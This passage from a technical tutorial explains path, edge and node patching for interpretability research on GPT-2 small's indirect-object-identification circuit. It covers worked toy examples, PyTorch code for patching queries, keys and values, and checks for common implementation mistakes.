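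Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, turned the idea into a procedure for neural networks. They give each component that reads a shared output its own copy of that output and of everything that produced it. They call this operation Treeify because the resulting graph is a tree, with one copy of the input for every path through the network.

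Their example is a network with two layers, *f*₀ and *f*₁, each of which adds its output to what it read:

*A*(*x*) = *f*₀(*x*) + *x*

*G*(*x*) = *f*₁(*A*(*x*)) + *A*(*x*)

Writing this out in full and numbering each appearance of *x* gives

*G*(*x*₀, *x*₁, *x*₂, *x*₃) = *f*₁(*f*₀(*x*₃) + *x*₂) + *f*₀(*x*₁) + *x*₀

The input *x*₃ belongs to the path through both layers, *x*₂ to the path through *f*₁ only, *x*₁ to the path through *f*₀ only, and *x*₀ to the path that skips both. To test whether *f*₁ uses the output of *f*₀, the experimenter sets *x*₃ to the counterfactual input and leaves the other three unchanged.

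Suppose *f*₀ doubles its input, *f*₁ squares its input, and *x* is 1 originally and 0 in the counterfactual. The unpatched output is 3² + 2 + 1 = 12. Patching only *x*₃ gives 1² + 2 + 1 = 4, a change of −8. Patching only *x*₂ gives 2² + 2 + 1 = 7, a change of −5. Patching both gives 3, a change of −9, although the separate changes sum to −13. Even when every path has its own input, the effects of patching paths separately may not sum to the effect of patching them together.

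In the linear model they do, and the copied graph explains where the three numbers came from. The sender's output has four routes to the final sum:

| Route from the sender | Contribution | Node patching removes it | Path patching removes it | Edge patching removes it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight to the output | 2 | yes | yes | yes |
| through the MLP | 0.5 | yes | yes | no |
| through the later head | −1 | yes | no | no |
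| through the later head, then the MLP | −0.25 | yes | no | no |
| **Total removed** | | 1.25 | 2.5 | 2 |

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues use the method to test explanations. A researcher names the paths that supposedly produce a behavior, feeds the counterfactual input to all the others, and measures how much the output changes. If the explanation is right, the output should hardly change. In a two-layer model without MLPs, they first tested a simple account of induction, the copying of a continuation that appeared earlier in the text. The paths in that account explained 28.2% of the effect, and adding more paths raised the figure to 73.5%. A list of heads would have been too coarse to specify the added paths, because they ran partly through heads the account already included.

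They feed the same counterfactual input to all the unimportant paths, partly because some paths cancel out. If *f*₀(*x*) is roughly −*x*, the path through *f*₀ and the path around it each have a large effect when patched alone, but almost none when patched together. Whether such paths seem important therefore depends on whether the experiment patches them one at a time. The same applies to a head whose output a later head erases.

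### Edge patching and the rule on MLPs

This section uses the terms node, edge and path patching as Miller does in *How To Do Patching Fast*. In edge patching, one receiver reads the sender's replacement value and every other component reads the sender's original value. Components after the receiver then recompute their outputs. Patching all the edges that leave a component is the same as patching the component. In the small model, patching the sender's edge to the output changes the result by −2, its edge to the MLP by −0.5, and its edge to the later head by +1.25. These changes sum to −1.25, the node patching result.

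Statisticians independently arrived at the same division. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2014), in *Causal Inference with a Graphical Hierarchy of Interventions*, define interventions on nodes, edges and paths, each type a special case of the next. They illustrate edge interventions with nicotine-free cigarettes. If smoking damages the heart only through nicotine, smoking such a cigarette has the same effect on the heart as not smoking, while the smoke's other effects continue.

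In the small model, path patching in Wang and colleagues' sense reduces to edge patching, because patching the sender's edges to the output and to the MLP removes exactly the 2 and the 0.5. This equivalence holds only because no head comes after the MLP. Suppose a later head writes *c* = *m*, which also enters the output, so the original output is 1.5. Patching the same two edges changes *m* from 0.25 to −0.25, *c* changes with it, and the output falls by 3. Wang and colleagues would freeze *c*, because it belongs to a head, and the output would fall by 2.5 as before.

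Their rule therefore covers the whole route from sender to receiver. A change may pass through one or more MLPs along the way, but not through another head. Miller classes the method as path patching because specifying only the first edge can't express this restriction.

The difference also affects running time. Because a component's input is a sum, a program can patch an edge by adding the change in the sender's output to the receiver's input. Miller's library does this for many edges at once. The shortcut fails when MLPs count as part of the connection, because the program then has to rerun them to compute their new outputs. General path patching takes even more computation, because the number of copies can grow exponentially with the number of layers.

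Edge patching can't handle some combinations of paths. Miller's example has two heads in the first layer, an MLP, and two heads in the next layer. The goal is to patch the path from the first early head through the MLP to the first late head, and the path from the second early head through the same MLP to the second late head. This requires a different MLP output for each late head, which only the copied graph allows.

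Wang and colleagues let the MLPs recompute because they wanted to study the attention heads. Miller says they expected the heads to matter most, since the task mainly requires moving information. Their evidence for this is mixed. Knocking out any single MLP other than the first left the model good at the task, but knocking out all the MLPs after the first made it unable to do the task. MLPs could therefore account for little of one head's "direct" effect and a substantial part of another's, and a path patching map doesn't show that share separately. Rerunning the sweep with the MLPs frozen gives a rough estimate of it.

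A student can freeze the MLPs by accident, for example by looping over every cached activation instead of only the head outputs. The map may still look reasonable, so it helps to check head 11.10, where the only later component is the layer 11 MLP. The head's score equals its node patching score if the MLPs are recomputed, and normally differs from it if they are frozen.

For a program that is supposed to do edge patching, the student can subtract the original final residual stream from the patched one. The difference should equal the change in the sender's own output, with nothing left over. (LayerNorm provides yet another route between components, even when the program freezes all their outputs.)

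### A relay or a correction

Node patching can give the same result for very different circuits. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes two that students can easily confuse. In mediation, component A affects the output only through component B. In amplification or calibration, A affects the output directly, while B receives A's signal and strengthens or partly cancels it.

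Three more small models show the problem. Each outputs 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual, and path patching freezes B.

| Circuit | Output | Node patching A | Node patching B | Path patching A to output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B relays A: *a* = 2, *b* = 0.5*a* | *b* | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| B amplifies A: *a* = 0.8, *b* = 0.25*a* | *a* + *b* | −1 | −0.2 | −0.8 |
| B cancels part of A: *a* = 2, *b* = −0.5*a* | *a* + *b* | −1 | +1 | −2 |

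Patching A gives −1 every time. Patching B tells these circuits apart, but only because B reads nothing except A. If the amplifying head also reads 0.8 from another component, and that input drops to 0 on the counterfactual prompt, then *b* is 1 and the output is 1.8. Node patching now gives −1 for both A and B, as it does for the relay. Path patching still separates the two circuits, giving −0.8 for the amplifier and 0 for the relay.

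If the student forgets to freeze B, the last column of scores repeats the first, and even the relay gets a direct arrow to the output.

The relay scores zero when B is frozen. This means only that it has no net effect along the routes the experiment left open, so a student who deletes every head that scores zero in the first sweep will delete the relays.

### Different meanings in current research

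Researchers don't agree on terms either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, defines path patching as replacing the activation along a single edge, which Miller calls edge patching. For the sender and output of the original small model, that definition gives −2, while Wang and colleagues' definition gives −2.5.

*Patch-Effect Graph Kernels for LLM Interpretability* (2026) uses "direct influence" in yet another sense. Its score is the effect, in the counterfactual run, of restoring components *u* and *v* together to their original values, minus the effect of restoring *u* alone. The paper interprets a large positive score as a sign that *v* mediates part of *u*'s effect. That interpretation needs care because the score measures only what *v* adds once *u* is restored, and a component that perfectly relays *u*'s effect adds nothing. In the small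 model, restoring the sender already brings the later head back to −1, so restoring the later head as well adds nothing and the score is 0, even though the later head carries −1.25 of the sender's effect.

Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026), in *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, studied which heads communicate while a model works through a chain of logical inferences. They first picked out important heads by node patching, then tested pairs of them. For each pair, they replaced the earlier head's output in a run on the original prompt, recorded the later head's changed output, and put only that output into a fresh run. This method, which they call total-effect path patching, resembles the four passes, except that nothing is frozen while the change travels from one head to the other.

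The score includes every route from the earlier head to the later one, through other heads as well as MLPs. This makes it suitable for testing dependence, but the authors state that it doesn't establish direct communication. Applied to the IOI circuit at S2 and END, the procedure would draw an arrow from duplicate token head 3.0 to name mover 9.9, because 3.0 affects the S-inhibition heads and they affect 9.9. The authors also warn that the score favors pairs whose later head strongly influences the output. Their diagram for one Llama model has an arrow from a head in layer 10 to a head in layer 14, which their text describes as a transfer of information. Given the limitations they state, the arrow means only that the later head depends on the earlier one, possibly through components in the three layers between them.

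Brunello, Cerutti and colleagues (2025), in *IPE*, instead isolated single paths from the input to the output. They objected that an edge score includes contributions from many other paths that share the edge. Their method passes a change along one path, component by component. At each step it adds the incoming change to the component's original input, computes the new output, and passes on only the difference from the original output.

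One route in the small model runs from the sender through the later head and the MLP to the output. The sender changes by −2, so the later head changes by +1. The MLP receives only that +1 and changes by +0.25, which changes the output by +0.25. This matches Pearl's path-specific effect. Patching the edge from the sender to the later head changes the output by +1.25 instead, because the change in *b* also reaches the output without going through the MLP.

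GPT-2 has too many paths to test them all. Brunello and colleagues search backward from the logits and extend a partial path only if its score is above a threshold. They assume that extending a path cannot increase its contribution, which is false in the small model. The path from the sender through the MLP contributes 0.5, but another path cancels part of it, so the MLP's total contribution to the output is 0.25. With a threshold of 0.3, the search would drop the MLP and miss the path that contributes 0.5.

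On the IOI task, the method recovered 97.5% of the components in Wang and colleagues' circuit but only 47.6% of its edges. On a benchmark where higher scores are better, its counterfactual version scored 2.24 with GPT-2 small, compared with 2.30 for ordinary edge patching. With the larger Qwen-2.5, it scored 0.35 against 1.21, which the paper attributes to a search that covered too few edges. The benchmark isn't a clean comparison, because it accepts only edge scores. The paper therefore had to give each edge the sum of the scores of the paths that used it, which discards much of what the method was designed to measure.

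## From S-inhibition heads to the name movers' queries

The first sweep identifies 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as the heads that write most of the answer, but it doesn't show what makes them write "Mary" rather than "John". These heads copy the name they attend to, so the next step is to find the earlier heads that control their attention. The receivers are now inputs of attention heads, so the program can no longer skip pass D.

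### Why the receiver is the query at END

An earlier head can influence a name mover through its values, its keys or its query. Wang and colleagues set the values aside because the name movers' value matrices appear to copy whatever name they read. They also thought the key at IO was unlikely to hold much information about the task, because IO comes early in the sentence.

Causal attention strengthens the argument about keys. IO and S1 come before S2, so information about which name is repeated can't affect their keys, but it can affect the query at END, where every earlier token is available.

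A head's preference between the two names depends on the query *q* at END and the keys *k* at the two positions:

weight on IO / weight on S1 = exp(*q* · (*k* at IO − *k* at S1) / 8)

With a hypothetical dot product of 16, the exponent is 2, and "Mary" gets 7.4 times as much attention as "John". If a patched query lowers the dot product to 4, the ratio falls to 1.65. The head then copies more of "John" into the output, even though the keys and values at the two names have not changed.

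In *MURANO*, a software framework for interpretability experiments, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) reproduced parts of the IOI analysis and found no measurable effect through the name movers' values. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the S-inhibition heads act at END and can directly change only the value there. The name movers mostly attend to IO, so the value at END contributes little to their output.

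The course notes in Bau Lab's *Circuit Discovery* agree with Wang and colleagues that the S-inhibition heads act on the name movers' queries.

### Passes C and D when the receiver is a head

Passes A and B are the same as in the first sweep. In pass C, the program again patches the sender and freezes the output of every other head, including the name movers, but it does not freeze the name movers' queries. Head 9.9 computes its query from a residual stream that contains the sender's change, and the program saves that query. The head then computes an attention pattern and an output, but the freeze overwrites the output with its original value.

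The new queries therefore don't affect the logits of pass C. In pass D, the program runs the original prompt with nothing frozen and the sender unpatched, and replaces only the name movers' queries at END with the new ones. The name movers attend according to these queries, and all later components run on the resulting activations.

The code below reuses `edit`, `names` and `baseline` from the first sweep. `rows` contains the index of each sentence in the batch, and `end` holds the position of END in each one, since templates differ in length.

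```python
receivers = {9: [6, 9], 10: [0]}                        # layer: heads
q_name = {L: f"blocks.{L}.attn.hook_q" for L in receivers}

def record(q, hook, layer, saved):
    saved[layer] = q.clone()

def insert(q, hook, layer, saved):
    q = q.clone()
    for head in receivers[layer]:
        q[rows, end, head] = saved[layer][rows, end, head]
    return q

for sender in all_144_heads:
    saved = {}
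    freeze = [(n, partial(edit, name=n, sender=sender)) for n in names]
    tap = [(q_name[L], partial(record, layer=L, saved=saved)) for L in receivers]
    model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=freeze + tap)           # pass C

    put = [(q_name[L], partial(insert, layer=L, saved=saved)) for L in receivers]
    logits = model.run_with_hooks(orig_tokens, fwd_hooks=put)           # pass D
    score[sender] = logit_diff(logits) - baseline
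```

The published algorithm repeats pass C for each receiver, but one run per sender is enough. The freeze holds all the receivers' outputs fixed, so recording one query can't affect another. The whole sweep takes 2 + 2 × 144 = 290 runs.

### The four heads

Wang and colleagues found that patching the paths from four heads (7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10) to the name movers' queries significantly reduces the logit difference. All four heads scored close to zero in the first sweep.

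They then patched all four heads at once and looked at where the name movers attended. On ordinary prompts, the name movers' attention to IO averaged 0.59. After the patch, the name movers attended more to S1 and less to IO. The four heads normally keep the name movers' attention away from the repeated name, which is why they are called S-inhibition heads.

Wang and colleagues also tested what information these heads write. For this they used node patching, replacing the four heads' outputs with outputs from altered sentences. The heads turned out to carry two signals, one for which name is repeated and one for where its first mention is. Inverting the name signal lowered the logit difference from 3.55 to 1.77, while inverting the position signal lowered it to −0.99. A simple formula fits all six combinations they tried, with an average error of 7% of the original score:

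logit difference ≈ 2.31 × position signal + 0.99 × name signal

The position signal is 1 when correct and −1 when inverted. The name signal can also be 0, for an unrelated name.

The reproduction by Bayat Makou and colleagues only partly agrees with the original map. They inserted the patched queries into one name mover at a time and reported each effect as a share of the gap between the original and counterfactual scores. Patching the queries of 9.9 lowered the logit difference by 28.9% of the gap, and patching those of 10.0 lowered it by 22.8%, but patching those of 9.6 raised it by 4.9%. The original map combines all the name movers, so these results don't contradict it, but they are a reason not to draw three equal arrows. A student who gets a small increase for 9.6 alone doesn't necessarily have a bug.

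GPT-2 medium, which has 24 layers, has the same kind of circuit. In *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023) traced the queries of five name movers back to heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.14. Some of the paper's figure captions have 13.13 instead, so anyone replicating it should test both. Using different subsets of the name movers as receivers made no noticeable difference, but the queries of the negative name mover 19.1 depended on a mostly different set of heads. Adding a negative name mover to the receiver list because it also attends to names would therefore mix two mechanisms.

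### What the faulty programs measure

A small model gives each common mistake a different number.

- The sender writes *a*, which is 2 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual.
- The receiver computes a query *q* = *a* and a value *v* = 0.5*a*, and writes *r* = *q* + *v*. (A real head multiplies values by attention weights, but addition keeps the arithmetic short.)
- A later head reads the receiver and writes *c* = −0.25*r*.
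- The output is 0.25*a* + *r* + *c*.

On the original prompt, *r* is 3, *c* is −0.75 and the output is 2.75. In a correct pass C, the program records *q* = 0. In pass D, *a* is 2 again and *v* is 1, so *r* is 0 + 1 = 1.

| Program | *a* | *r* | *c* | Output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | −0.25 | 1.25 | −1.5 |
| Freezes the query in pass C | 2 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.75 | 0 |
| Records the receiver's recomputed output, not its query | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | −2.25 |
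| Keeps the later head frozen in pass D | 2 | 1 | −0.75 | 0.75 | −2 |
| Reads the score from pass C | 0 | 3 | −0.75 | 2.25 | −0.5 |
| Patches the sender again in pass D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2.75 |

Five of the six programs produce a negative score, so a student who checks only the sign will accept four wrong programs.

### Freezing or recording the wrong thing in pass C

Only the outputs of the other heads should be frozen. A student who freezes every activation in the cache, including the queries, records the original query and puts it back, so every score is zero. The mistake is easy to make because "freeze all the other heads" sounds as if it covers everything inside a head.

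The opposite mistake is to let the receiver's output change along with its query. Merullo and colleagues summarize pass C as restoring every downstream component except the receivers, which recompute. This works if "receiver" means a query. If a student takes it to mean the whole head, 9.9 writes a changed output in layer 9, and 10.0 reads that output when it computes its query. The recorded query then includes the sender's effect through 9.9, which the experiment was supposed to block. To test for this, the student can record 10.0's query twice, once with 10.0 as the only receiver and once with all three. The two recordings should be identical.

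Recording the receiver's output instead of its query can produce two very different maps, depending on whether the recorder or the freeze runs first, since both use the same hook point. If the recorder runs first, it saves an output that reflects changes in the query, key and value together, so inserting this output in pass D measures all three routes at once. On this task the map may still look nearly right, because a change at END acts mainly through the query. The student would then report an effect on queries without having separated it from effects through the key and value.

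If the recorder runs after the freeze, it saves the original output for every sender except the name movers, 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0. When one of these is the sender, the hook has just given it its counterfactual output, and the recorder saves that instead. The map is then blank except for the name movers' three cells. Those cells show the effect of node patching each head, although the map looks like a clean path patching result.

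The framework by Bayat Makou and colleagues prevents one form of this confusion. Its addresses can specify a head's query, key or value, but only the path patching operation accepts such addresses. This operation also freezes head outputs, records the chosen input and can optionally freeze the MLPs, so students can use it to check a program they wrote by hand.

In newer models, "the query" can mean the vector before or after further processing. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (2026), a study of models that process images and text, replaced queries after two further steps, a normalization and a rotation that encodes the token's position. GPT-2 has neither step. A student who adapts the program to a model that has them must record and insert the query at the same stage. Recording it after the rotation and inserting it before the rotation would rotate it twice. Keys need even more care, because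 four heads shared each set of keys in the study's model, and overwriting the keys for one head would have changed them for the other three.

### Mistakes in pass D

The program should remove all freezing before pass D. If the student reuses the hooks from pass C, the program patches the sender again and overwrites the name movers' outputs, so the new queries have no effect and the result is the same as in pass C. If the student removes the sender's patch but freezes all 144 heads, every score is zero.

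A more careful student might unfreeze only the name movers. The new queries then change the name movers' outputs, but the later heads' outputs stay fixed. This measures a narrower path, from the sender to the name movers' queries and then from the name movers to the output with no other head in between. It is a reasonable experiment, but Wang and colleagues recomputed the later heads, some of which can compensate for a change in the name movers. To check which version a program runs, the student can compare the output of 11.10 at END in passes B and D with 8.6 as the sender. If the two outputs are identical to the last digit, the later heads are still frozen.

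Reading the score from pass C repeats the first sweep, so the two maps match exactly, and a student who compares them will notice. But a student who sweeps only layers 0 to 8 to save time will see an almost empty map and may conclude that no earlier head controls the queries.

Students who patch the sender again in pass D usually think of the patch as part of the setup for every run. In pass D, the sender should affect the output only through the recorded queries. If it is patched as well, its change also reaches the output directly, through other heads, and through the name movers' keys and values. The score is then close to the sender's total effect, so any head that matters by another route stands out along with the S-inhibition heads.

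Published descriptions can encourage this mistake. *Identifying a Circuit for Verb Conjugation in GPT-2* (2025) describes path patching as replacing a head's activation with one from a counterfactual input and measuring the change in the output. This is node patching, because it has no receiver. The paper also subtracts the patched score from the baseline, so a helpful head's score is positive there but negative in the IOI maps.

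### One receiver or all of them

Wang and colleagues' algorithm inserts the recorded queries of all receivers in the same pass D. Running pass D once per receiver instead measures each receiver's effect separately, and neither the sum nor the average of those scores has to match the joint effect. The separate figures from Bayat Makou and colleagues add up to a drop of 46.8% of the gap and average 15.6%, but the joint effect could differ from both.

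One reason is specific to these three heads. If the program inserts only 9.9's query, 10.0 computes its own query in pass D, and 9.9's new output can affect that query. Inserting all three queries prevents this by fixing 10.0's query at its recorded value.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove more generally that, in node patching, the effect of patching a group of components is the sum of their separate effects plus an interaction term for every subgroup of two or more. These terms can be large. In GPT-2 small, replacing the outputs of all 144 heads lowered the logit difference by 3.68, while replacing only those of the 26 heads in the IOI circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Senders can interact too, so measuring the effect of patching all four S-inhibition heads together requires a separate run.

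Students who report a score should list the receivers and state whether the program patched them together. "8.6 to the name movers" could mean any of four experiments, one for each of the three name movers and one for all three together.

### Layer order gives exact zeros

A head can't influence the query of any head in its own layer or an earlier one. With 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 as receivers, senders in layers 10 and 11 must therefore score exactly zero. Senders in layer 9 can have an effect only through 10.0, which reads their outputs directly and through the layer 9 MLP. If the student removes 10.0 from the receivers, the layer 9 row of the map must become zero too.

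This check catches two mistakes, reading the score from pass C and patching the sender again in pass D, because both give heads 10.7 and 11.10 large scores. It also catches the three-cell map, since head 10.0 is in layer 10. It can't catch frozen queries, which make every cell zero, or later heads left frozen in pass D.

*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) used layer order as a control in a different experiment on the IOI circuit, where the intervention could affect ten heads in layers 10 and 11 but not ten others in layer 8 and earlier. Because the circuit and its layers were already known, the experimenters couldn't adjust the two groups to suit their results. Before running the sweep, a student can get the same benefit by writing down which cells must be zero.

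### Reinserting queries with a known answer

Another check is to run pass C without patching any sender, record the queries and insert them in pass D. The logits should equal those of pass B. If they don't, the program may be mixing up heads, sentences or positions, or recording the query at one stage and inserting it at another. A program that mistakenly freezes the queries also passes this test, so a second test is needed in which patching should change the logits.

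To check that the program recomputes the name movers' queries, the student can patch every head in layers 0 to 8 at once with its output from pass A. The residual stream at END starts from the same vector in both prompts, so the recorded queries of 9.6 and 9.9 must match those from pass A. For the query of 10.0 to match, the student must also patch the heads in layer 9. If the program freezes the queries, they will match those from pass B instead.

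Inserting these full counterfactual queries in pass D also shows how much the logit difference changes when the name movers' queries lose all information specific to the original prompt. Students can compare a single head's effect with this change. If the full queries change the logit difference by −1.5 and head 8.6 alone accounts for −0.5 (invented numbers), head 8.6 matters a lot but can't be the only source of the effect.

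### Where the receivers attend

The student should record the name movers' attention patterns at END in passes B and D, with all four S-inhibition heads as senders, because a drop in the logit difference doesn't show that their attention shifted as the explanation requires. Attention to IO should fall and attention to S1 should rise.

Students can check their setup by looking at the attention pattern before patching. Bayat Makou and colleagues measured average attention to IO of 0.812 for head 9.9, 0.742 for 9.6 and 0.460 for 10.0. A student who gets 0.1 for 9.9 is probably using the wrong positions.

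Averaging attention to the first name in every sentence is an indexing mistake that can completely hide the patch's effect. Suppose that IO comes first in half the sentences and S1 in the other half, and that the patch lowers attention to IO from 0.6 to 0.4 and raises attention to S1 from 0.1 to 0.3 (invented numbers). The average attention to the first name is then 0.35 both before and after the patch. To see the change, the student has to look up the positions of IO and S1 separately for each sentence.

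You can also use the attention pattern to detect a program that patches a head's output instead of its query. Patching a head's output can't change that head's pattern, so if the score falls while the patterns of 9.6 and 9.9 stay exactly the same, the program never changed their queries.

A shift in attention toward S1 is more convincing if patching other heads doesn't produce it. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) compared its patches with patches of the same number of random heads outside the circuit, at the same positions. Merullo and colleagues ran a similar control on another task, in which GPT-2 medium had to name the color of an object. Blocking three heads' attention to the question lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 35%, while doing the same to random heads in those layers left it at 49.9%. For the name movers, the student can draw four heads at random from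 the other 20 in layers 7 and 8, patch them as senders, and repeat this several times. If the random groups move attention from IO to S1 about as much as the S-inhibition heads do, the experiment hasn't shown that the effect is specific to those four.

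## Values at S2 and keys after S1: patching the right positions

At END, the four S-inhibition heads write a signal that depends on where S1 is, although they don't attend to S1. Wang and colleagues found that these heads put an average of 0.51 of their attention on S2, so earlier heads must have already moved the information about S1's position there. Two more path patching experiments identify those earlier heads and the heads they depend on.

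Both experiments reuse the program for queries, but with a different receiver. The new difficulty is that they patch positions in the middle of the sentence, and these positions differ from prompt to prompt.

### Values at S2

Wang and colleagues patched paths to the queries, keys and values of the S-inhibition heads. The values mattered most, and the queries had no significant effect. For the value experiment, the program records the values of 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 in pass C and inserts them at S2 in pass D. Only a few lines change:

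```python
receivers = {7: [3, 9], 8: [6, 10]}
v_name = {L: f"blocks.{L}.attn.hook_v" for L in receivers}

def insert(v, hook, layer, saved):
    v = v.clone()
    for head in receivers[layer]:
        v[rows, s2, head] = saved[layer][rows, s2, head]    # was: end
    return v
```

A student who forgets to change `end` to `s2` gets no error message. The program instead measures what the S-inhibition heads read from their own position, so the heads that write at S2 do not appear on the map.

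In the correct map, patching any of four heads significantly lowers the logit difference: the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0, and the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9. Senders in layers 8 to 11 must score exactly zero, because no receiver comes after them.

Wang and colleagues also tested what these heads pass on. When they replaced the heads' outputs with outputs from sentences that carried a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads themselves. Outputs from sentences with a different repeated name in the same place had less than 8% of that effect. The heads therefore mainly pass on the location of S1. The name is available at S2 anyway, since the token there is "John". For lack of time, they didn't examine the weights to see how the heads do this.

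### Keys in place of values

GPT-2's keys and values have the same shape, so typing `hook_k` instead of `hook_v` causes no error. Students can make the same mistake with a ready-made function. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.patching* describes one that patches every head's output, query, key, value and attention pattern and stacks the five maps in that order. Slice 2 is the key map and slice 3 is the value map. (These maps show node patching across all positions.)

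In the published key experiment, patching the duplicate token heads 0.1 and 3.0 raises the logit difference, because they affect the S-inhibition heads' keys and values with opposite signs. Patching heads 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10 lowers it, which gives them the negative scores of helpful heads. These scores are correct for keys, but a student who labels them "values" will wrongly conclude that the duplicate token heads work against the task and that the signal comes from 5.8, 5.9 and 0.10.

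The key at S2 affects how strongly the S-inhibition heads attend to S2, and the value determines what they read there. Wang and colleagues suggest that the three additional heads use this route to amplify the position signal. They call these heads "fuzzy" because their attention is spread out. Head 5.8, for example, attends to S1+1 more than to any other token except the first, but with a weight below 0.1.

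Inserting keys and values together can hide an effect. If patching a head changes the logit difference by −0.3 through the values and by +0.2 through the keys (invented numbers), the combined score is about −0.1, and the student may dismiss the head as unimportant.

To find out which input the program replaced, the student can compare the attention pattern of head 7.3 in passes B and D. Inserting values leaves the pattern exactly the same, whereas inserting keys changes it. Head 8.6 is less suitable for this test because changes in the output of 7.3 and 7.9 can alter its queries and keys.

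### Keys at S1+1

An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token. In the example sentence, the query of 5.5 at the second "John" has to match the key at "went". The word "went" doesn't itself show that it follows "John", so an earlier head must add that information to the residual stream at that position. The receivers are therefore the keys of 5.5 and 6.9 at S1+1.

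In this experiment, Wang and colleagues found that patching either of the previous token heads, 2.2 or 4.11, lowers the logit difference. Earlier research had described a query-based mechanism in GPT-2, so they also patched paths to the induction heads' queries at S2, but found no significant effect.

In pass D, a different key at S1+1 changes how much head 5.5 attends to that position from S2, which changes the head's output at S2. The S-inhibition heads attend from END to S2 and carry this change to the name movers' queries. If the student leaves any of these heads frozen, part or all of the effect disappears.

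Knockouts by Wang and colleagues give a sense of how much the heads matter. They disabled everything outside the circuit, then a whole group inside it, and then restored one head of the group at a time:

| Group knocked out | Logit difference | After restoring one head |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | 0.60 | 1.90 (0.1), 1.66 (0.10), 1.05 (3.0) |
| Induction heads 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | 0.97 | 2.12 (5.5), 1.46 (6.9) |
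| Previous token heads 2.2, 4.11 | 1.31 | 2.28 (4.11), 1.75 (2.2) |

A knockout removes a head's effects by every route, so we can't tell from these numbers whether a head acts through keys or values. They do suggest that head 4.11 matters more than 2.2, and 5.5 more than 6.9.

Students can also check the heads' roles without patching. Wang and colleagues gave the model 100 random tokens, repeated once, and measured attention at fixed distances. Heads 4.11 and 2.2 attended most to the previous token. In the second half, 3.0 and 0.1 were among the top three heads for attention to the token 100 places back, the earlier copy, and 5.5 and 6.9 were among the top five for the token 99 places back, the one after that copy. Students who get the distance wrong by one will confuse duplicate token heads with induction heads.

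### When position matters

As in the first sweep, patching the sender at every position in pass C is harmless, because the frozen heads can't carry the change from one position to another. The value recorded at S2 therefore depends only on the sender's output at S2.

Pass D is different, because the heads there combine information from many positions. When the program inserts new values into head 7.3, the attention weights stay the same, and the head's weighted average at END changes by

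Σ (attention from END to position *p*) × (change in the value at *p*)

The change in head 7.3's output is an attention-weighted sum over every position where the program inserted a new value. Suppose the head's attention weight is 0.5 on S2 and 0.2 on S1, and the sender changes the value by −2 at S2 and by +3 at S1. (These numbers are invented, and each stands in for a 64-number vector of value changes.) Inserting only at S2 changes the output by 0.5 × (−2) = −1. Inserting at both positions changes it by −1 + 0.2 × 3 = −0.4, because the effect through S1 partly cancels the effect through S2.

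Patching keys at the wrong positions can be even more misleading, because attention weights depend on the differences between scores. If two positions have scores of 2 and 0, a head gives them weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Lowering the first score by 2 makes the weights equal. Lowering both scores by 2 changes nothing, so a program that inserts keys at every position could miss the effect completely.

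It is therefore enough to choose the right position when inserting the values. Patching the sender at S2 and inserting the values at every position is equivalent only if all the receivers are in one layer. If 7.3 and 8.6 are both receivers, inserting at every position also keeps 8.6's values at other positions unchanged, when some of them should respond to 7.3.

Node patching has no such protection. Nothing is frozen, so every position where the program patches a head can affect the result.

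### One list of positions for a whole batch

Two of the published templates give sentences of exactly 15 tokens, but S2 is at index 10 in one and at index 12 in the other:

| Sentence | Index 10 | Index 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to | John (S2) | a |
| Then, John and Mary had a long argument, and afterwards John said to | and | John (S2) |

The student stores the two positions in a tensor and uses it as an index:

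```python
pos = torch.tensor([10, 12])

z = torch.zeros(2, 15)
z[:, pos] = 1                   # z.sum() is 4

z = torch.zeros(2, 15)
z[torch.arange(2), pos] = 1     # z.sum() is 2
```

The first version overwrites both positions in both sentences, because the colon selects every row and PyTorch applies the whole list of positions to each. The second version pairs each row with its own position. Neither version raises an error, because the two sides of an assignment such as `v[:, pos, head] = saved[:, pos, head]` always have the same shape.

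With one template, all the entries in `pos` are equal and the mistake has no effect. Each template that puts S2 at a new index adds one wrongly overwritten position to every sentence in the batch. Counting every word and punctuation mark as one token, the 15 templates of Wang and colleagues put S2 at six different indices, from 9 to 14. If the batch includes all six, the mistake overwrites six positions in every sentence, five of them wrong. Adding more sentences from the same templates doesn't increase that number.

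In nine of the 15 templates, positions 9 to 14 also include END. Under node patching, a map meant to show S2 would then contain large effects for the name movers, which act at END. The student might conclude that head 9.9 acts at both S2 and END.

In the value experiment, a faulty index in the sender's patch does no harm if the insertion uses the right index. A faulty index in the insertion lets in the other routes, because the program patches the sender at every position.

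Printing the shape of the indexed tensor reveals the mistake. For 200 sentences, `v[rows, pos, head]` has shape 200 by 64, while `v[:, pos, head]` has shape 200 by 200 by 64.

### Indices that point to the wrong word

If the student counts positions in the example sentence without a start marker but the model's input has one, the index for S2 selects the comma before "John", and the index for S1+1 selects S1. S-inhibition heads probably read little from the comma, so the map will be faint, and the student may conclude that no earlier head provides input to them.

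This can easily happen when a dataset stores each sentence as both text and tokens. *attribution_path_patch.py* builds its dataset without the marker. Passing the tokens to the model adds no marker, but if you pass the text, TransformerLens adds one by default and the stored positions are off by one.

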